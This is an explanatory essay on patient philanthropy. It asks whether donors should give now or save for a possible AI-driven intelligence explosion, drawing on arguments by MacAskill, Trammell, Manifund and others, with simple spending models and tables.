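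MacAskill had written that an altruist a few decades earlier would not have thought of these risks. He later told Shulman that this claim was "probably just wrong", though he wondered whether someone in the 1950s would have picked AI over other worries. One group of idealistic futurists in the 1980s, for example, concentrated on nanotechnology. MacAskill's inductive argument works well for 1600, but if Shulman is right about 1960, it fails for the period most like the coming decades.

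Mogensen notes that MacAskill nearly always compares the past with the present and says little about whether people in 1600, for example, were more influential than people in 1300. MacAskill's evidence therefore mostly supports the claim that people today are more influential than anyone before them, which is the kind of claim his base-rate argument treats as suspect.

Mogensen also finds the line between direct spending and investment unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but when he lists what people in 1600 could have done directly, he includes shaping lasting values through religion. Defining investment as anything done for a distant payoff would remove the inconsistency, but then everything longtermists do would count as investment, and they would have no choice to make between the two.

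His most damaging objection is that a rise in how much good direct spending can do doesn't show that saving is better. Suppose spending and investing have always done equally well, and both have improved. Past experience would then give a donor no reason to prefer either. MacAskill makes the right comparison, between spending and saving, for 1600, when he says the money would have been better saved. For 1920 and 1970 he argues only that people today can do more good than people could then.

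### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual in two ways that matter. One is that everybody lives on a single planet. If humanity spreads to the stars, almost everyone who ever lives will belong to a much larger civilisation. For now, one disaster could kill everybody, any sum of money is a larger share of the world's wealth than it would be of that civilisation's, and people can reach almost anyone instantly. Shulman put great weight on today's smaller population. A lock-in might be just as likely when humanity is settling other galaxies, but billions of times as many people might then be competing to shape it.

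MacAskill thinks this should cause a "major update" towards HH, but not a decisive one. The risk from asteroids is only about 1 in 100 million a year, and a second planet would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence. He also told Shulman that a small population is no advantage if nobody yet knows how to affect the long run. People may remain mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, so this generation isn't unusual in living on one planet.

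The other unusual feature is fast growth, which he considers the better argument. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. This can't last, because even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. During fast growth, people invent things quickly and so are more likely to discover a technology that decides the future. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that the present belongs to the most influential 10,000 years.

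A commenter on the forum post thought this deserved more weight than MacAskill gave it. The growth rate has already risen by a factor of 1,000 or more over human history. Another tenfold rise would produce more growth in a century than in all of history so far, and the commenter put the chance of this happening within the next century at over 10%. MacAskill's reservation is that rapid change also makes long-term plans unreliable, which removes one advantage of donors who think far ahead.

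These concessions make the figure of 1 in 100 million a poor guide to what anyone should believe now. But they don't support Restricted-HH, because humanity will probably still be on one planet in 200 years and may still be growing fast.

### How special the present has to be

Trammell's test for spending is much easier to pass than HH, since this century need only be the most important of the next ten or so. If all ten are equally likely, the starting probability is 1 in 10. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to 1 in 2, so MacAskill's base-rate argument has little force here. But MacAskill warns that even a small chance of keeping a fund going for more than 1,000 years could matter, because the fund would be so large.

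But an important century doesn't by itself justify spending at the start of it. Wiblin observed that people who call this century pivotal may mean that one year in it will be. If that year is 2057, donors should save until then. Trammell's 400-year plateau of high influence illustrates the same point. At 5% a year, a fund would grow to 26 million times its original size by year 350. An annual loss rate of 0.5% implies an 83% chance of losing the fund by then, but the expected sum is still about 4.5 million times the original.

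Trammell also argued that interest rates should already reflect any danger everyone can see. If everyone expected a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, lenders would demand about 1% more interest, which would make up for the risk of waiting. Wiblin asked whether rates had jumped during the Cuban missile crisis. Trammell thought they hadn't risen much, because people didn't know how great the danger was. On this view, a danger is a reason to spend early only if the donor has noticed something investors have missed.

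How much a donor should spend early depends on how long the influential period lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that η is 1 and the loss rate is 0.5% (these numbers are not Trammell's). The donor should then divide today's fund between years in proportion to each year's influence multiplied by the chance that the fund survives until then.

| Period that is ten times as influential as later years | Share of today's fund to spend in the next decade |
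|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Next 400 years | 6% |
| Next 100 years | 11% |
| Next 10 years | 34% |

A plateau of 400 years hardly changes the answer, because nearly all the years in which the fund is likely to survive are equally good. Spending half the fund in the next decade would be justified only if that decade were about 20 times as influential as later ones. But this threshold depends on η. If η is 2 and the return is 5%, the donor should spend 24% of the fund even in an ordinary decade, and half if the decade is ten times as influential.

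## What a near AI transition does to the case for waiting

An AI transition in the next few years could make the coming decade influential enough to justify heavy spending. When Wiblin and colleagues raised this in 2020, Trammell made an exception to his advice to wait. He said that if transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) was coming soon, donors had a "very important and fleeting opportunity" to spend and should take it. He was mostly thinking of people who expected it within ten years. If it was further off, he again found it unclear whether donors should spend now, because an even better opportunity might come up in the meantime.

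Trammell saw reasons both for and against waiting. AI might end the world, in which case any money still in the fund would do nothing. It might also make everyone so rich that later donors would have no serious problems left to spend on. But AI could raise the return on capital and give trustees better ways to use the money. Funds might last longer too, because AI systems could protect property rights and help hold an institution to its founders' purpose. Trammell thought these benefits didn't quite outweigh the case for spending.

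He didn't make the same exception for Covid-19, which was spreading when the interview came out. Most of the damage would come within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were willing to pay for the response. He thought patient donors should wait until they were richer or a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects arose. An AI transition could easily be such a crisis.

### Dangers that money can and can't reduce

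Wiblin was surprised that a 1% chance of human extinction every year would hardly change Trammell's plan. He and Trammell worked out that the effect depends on whether anyone can reduce the danger. If rays from space had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year and no defence was possible, the danger would add only one percentage point to the loss rate, δ. With a 5% return and an ordinary loss rate of 0.5%, the best share to spend each year would rise from 0.5% to 1.5% if η is 1, and from 2.75% to 3.25% if η is 2.

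A danger that money can reduce also makes the present more influential. If the chance to reduce it is shrinking, so that influentialness falls by 10% a year, the best share at η = 1 jumps to 11.5%. The urgency therefore comes mostly from what donors can do about the danger rather than from its size. Trammell noted that money probably couldn't have changed much during the Cuban missile crisis, when presidents and other leaders had the influence. If a few company heads and governments decide how the AI transition goes, and donors can't sway them, the danger may do little more than raise δ.

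Trammell argued that if everyone can see the danger, higher interest rates may offset the extra δ. He thought the same was true of lock-in, though perhaps to a lesser extent. If the constitution of a world government were about to be written, many people would borrow to hire lobbyists, which would push up interest rates.

Markets may not react much to a crisis that lasts a week, because even a rich person can't spend a fortune that quickly. Trammell expected several years of high risk to affect them visibly. But according to Forethought's summary of MacAskill and Davidson's July 2026 conversation, the market doesn't seem to be pricing in transformative AI. If so, donors have a reason to spend, because ordinary interest doesn't compensate them for the risk, but also a reason to save, because some AI investments are too cheap.

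### Is the transition a deadline?

In 2022, Tristan Cook and a colleague modelled the timing of spending on AI safety. Their model tracks the money, research and influence of the people working on AI risk. At some point a "fire alarm" may make it obvious that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, is close. Funders can then spend everything they have left, and safety research may achieve more per dollar than before. Trammell pointed out a subtle problem in how the model handled this last stage. Cook accepted the point but had not rerun the model with a correction. In his forum post *Some takes on patient philanthropy*, he was still confident that funders should spend on AI risk at a higher rate.

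Cook guessed that money would probably be of no use after AGI. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, makes the same assumption in a simple model for his own donations. He wants to give an equal amount every year until the singularity, after which he expects his money not to matter, but he doesn't know when it will come. In Trammell's formula, such a deadline adds to the loss rate. If the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the best spending rate at η = 1 is about 10.5% a year.

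Trammell doesn't seem to have publicly revised his advice on when to give since 2020. In March 2026 he appeared on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* to discuss wealth after full automation. He argued that the economist Thomas Piketty was probably wrong about runaway inequality in the past but right about the future. Today, extra machines need workers to run them, so capital becomes less useful as it accumulates. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears, and the owners of capital can keep taking a larger share of income.

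This matters for patient donors, although the episode wasn't about giving. A donor who already owns capital before full automation could grow much richer relative to everyone else, while one who planned to save from wages might have no wages to save. Trammell also discussed why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones, which would weaken the objection that poor people's incomes may grow faster than the fund. But he expects family dynasties and inheritance to matter far more, so a patient fund would have many more patient rivals. Governments could also be tempted to seize such concentrated wealth.

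### MacAskill's shorter wait

MacAskill has changed his position more openly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argued that people should prepare now for a century's worth of change in a decade, which MacAskill thought would probably start within three to seven years. An 80,000 Hours interview about the paper includes a chapter on how he had been "wrong(ish)" about AI timelines and the hinge of history.

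In 2019 MacAskill distrusted informal arguments that the present is special. By 2025 he thought that reasoning from the details of a case, which he calls the inside view, had done well on the coronavirus, vaccines, solar power and AI progress. Some of the people who reasoned this way had bet on their conclusions and earned far higher returns than the market. Wiblin replied that people usually avoid such reasoning because they worry about fooling themselves with arguments that merely sound good, and MacAskill agreed. A few successes picked out afterwards can't show how often the method fails, but they count against treating informal arguments about AI as nearly worthless, as MacAskill came close to doing in his base-rate argument.

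Under the new view, Trammell still saw a case for large donors to wait. He and Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect her investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. At Trammell's 5% a year, that growth would take 47 to 94 years. They make the case for spending most of the money during the intelligence explosion, and they don't treat AGI as a deadline for spending all of it. Wiblin had suggested something similar in 2020, when he asked whether people worried about AI should save for another 5, 10 or 15 years and spend at a slightly better moment.

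The argument also depends on what money will buy. Charities struggle to grow today because they can't hire good people fast enough. AI that can replace human workers would remove that limit and make research and advice cheap. Large institutions would be slow to adapt, leaving what Forethought's summary calls "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who move faster. A donor could use AI to research pandemic defences, information security or how AI systems work inside. She could also pay for progress in population ethics. MacAskill had earlier given the immaturity of fields like this one as a reason to leave decisions to later generations.

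In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss problems beyond AI takeover and how donors might spend money even after superintelligence arrives. Waiting is easier to justify for those problems. A donor who mainly worries that humans will lose control of AI needs her money to take effect before anyone relies on AI to spend it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper has sections on challenges that arise, and opportunities that close, too early to leave to a trustworthy superintelligence.

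MacAskill and Davidson raise several problems with their own case. New donors may take the best opportunities, and a richer world may have fewer good ones. Spending too much too fast could attract grifters. The donor's values may also drift while she waits, so they consider ways she could bind herself, such as irrevocably giving the money to independent foundations with fixed constitutions.

MacAskill himself worries that learning to give away large sums well may take a series of real-world steps that AI labour can't speed up. Wiblin had made a similar point to Trammell, with the example of a building whose top floor can't go up before the ground floor. Trammell replied that much of this shows up in his model as diminishing returns, and that donors should therefore spend at least a little every year. The problem is worse for MacAskill's plan because an intelligence explosion might last only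 a few years, and the value of each extra dollar falls faster when a donor has less time to spend a huge fund.

### How much to hold back

Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, replied to MacAskill in August 2026 with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. The reply describes a draft in which he estimates that a large donor might want to give away 5% of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. If "budget" means all the money she has set aside for giving, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% a year, well below the 5% a year that US law requires of private foundations.

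A simple example (not MacAskill's or Manifund's) shows what would justify such different answers. Suppose a donor spends part of her fund now and the rest during the intelligence explosion, and other donors don't affect her choice. If her investments grow tenfold and the two periods are equally influential, she should hold back 10^((1−η)/η) dollars for every dollar she spends now. The table gives the share of today's fund she should hold back in this case and some variations of it.

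| Assumption about the later period | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold return | 91% | 50% | 24% |
| Hundredfold return | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| Tenfold return, but an even chance that money is useless by then | 71% | 33% | 18% |
| Tenfold return, and ten times as influential | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

A high return is a reason to save more only if η, which measures how quickly returns to spending diminish, is below 1. At η = 2 it is a reason to save less, because a small sum will grow into a large one. With a tenfold return and equal influence in both periods, holding back 95%, as MacAskill's figure implies, makes sense only if η is about 0.44. At η = 1, the later period would have to be 19 times as influential, whatever the return. So unless returns to spending diminish slowly, high investment returns aren't enough to support MacAskill's figure, and he also needs cheap AI labour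 to make each dollar achieve much more.

The example leaves out other donors' money, which is the basis of Manifund's main objection. Many future donors who expect transformative AI already own shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with hers. Manifund imagines a donor whose $1 billion would be half of all funding this year. If she waits for her money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors have yet to give will also have grown tenfold. Her $10 billion will then be about 1% of a trillion-dollar pool.

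Manifund measures a donor's impact by her share of all giving. That measure suits elections and other contests better than research, where her money still pays for more work even if others give far more. But new money lowers the value of hers by funding the best projects first. If she is too small a donor to affect the total, a tenfold return makes waiting worthwhile only if other donors' spending on the same projects grows less than 100-fold at η = 0.5, tenfold at η = 1, or about threefold at η = 2. In Manifund's example, that spending grows 1,000-fold. The newsletter FreakTakes describes a scenario from Nan Ransohoff, who runs Stripe Climate, in which AI donors give $50 billion a year. With that figure, spending would still grow 500-fold.

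These comparisons assume that the new donors will fund the same projects and that good projects won't multiply as AI labour gets cheaper. But some of the new money is already coming. The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026, and nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, quotes MacAskill telling *The Sunday Times* that this was "a huge unlock of charitable money" that would arrive in stages over the next year. A donor who gives before that money arrives can still fund projects that the new donors would otherwise fund.

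MacAskill and Davidson find the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, perhaps partly because a near AI transition would make other donors far richer. In Trammell's model, small donors had the most to gain from patience because their impatient rivals would run out of money. A small donor can also put all her money into the best projects while funding is scarce, whereas a large donor may struggle to spend everything well this year.

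### What early money can do

MacAskill supports some giving now. Manifund quotes him as saying that today's opportunities might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He also thinks the best option is often to spend now on things that will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund largely agrees, but argues that ordinary grants already do this. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust, and donors need practice and results to learn from. If MacAskill's worry about slow real-world learning is right, this is a strong argument for giving much more than 5% early.

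Manifund is less convincing when it argues that donors could easily spend more today. It points to the $20 billion it expects people to spend on the 2026 American elections, and says having wise leaders in office during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. But total election spending doesn't show how much difference another dollar would make. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it has an interest in the answer.

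Manifund also objects to leaving the work to AI. MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually hand the running of her foundation to "some aligned AI", meaning one that reliably does what people want. Manifund says that giving such systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This objection is serious for money meant to make AI trustworthy, since the plan works only if somebody has already largely done that. It matters less for money meant for biodefence or for giving ordinary people access to good AI advice.

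The expected returns are uncertain too. A commenter on Manifund's post argued that if such profits were easy to make, the people who could make them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. The AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026) that the stock market dropped sharply in November 2026. A donor who has to spend during a fall like that could lose a lot of money, even if her forecast about the intelligence explosion is right.

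She also can't be sure how long she will have to wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote the same month that AI able to do all remote work might or might not arrive within a year. If she expects the transition to take longer than the ten years Trammell had in mind, the choice is still unclear, as he said in 2020.
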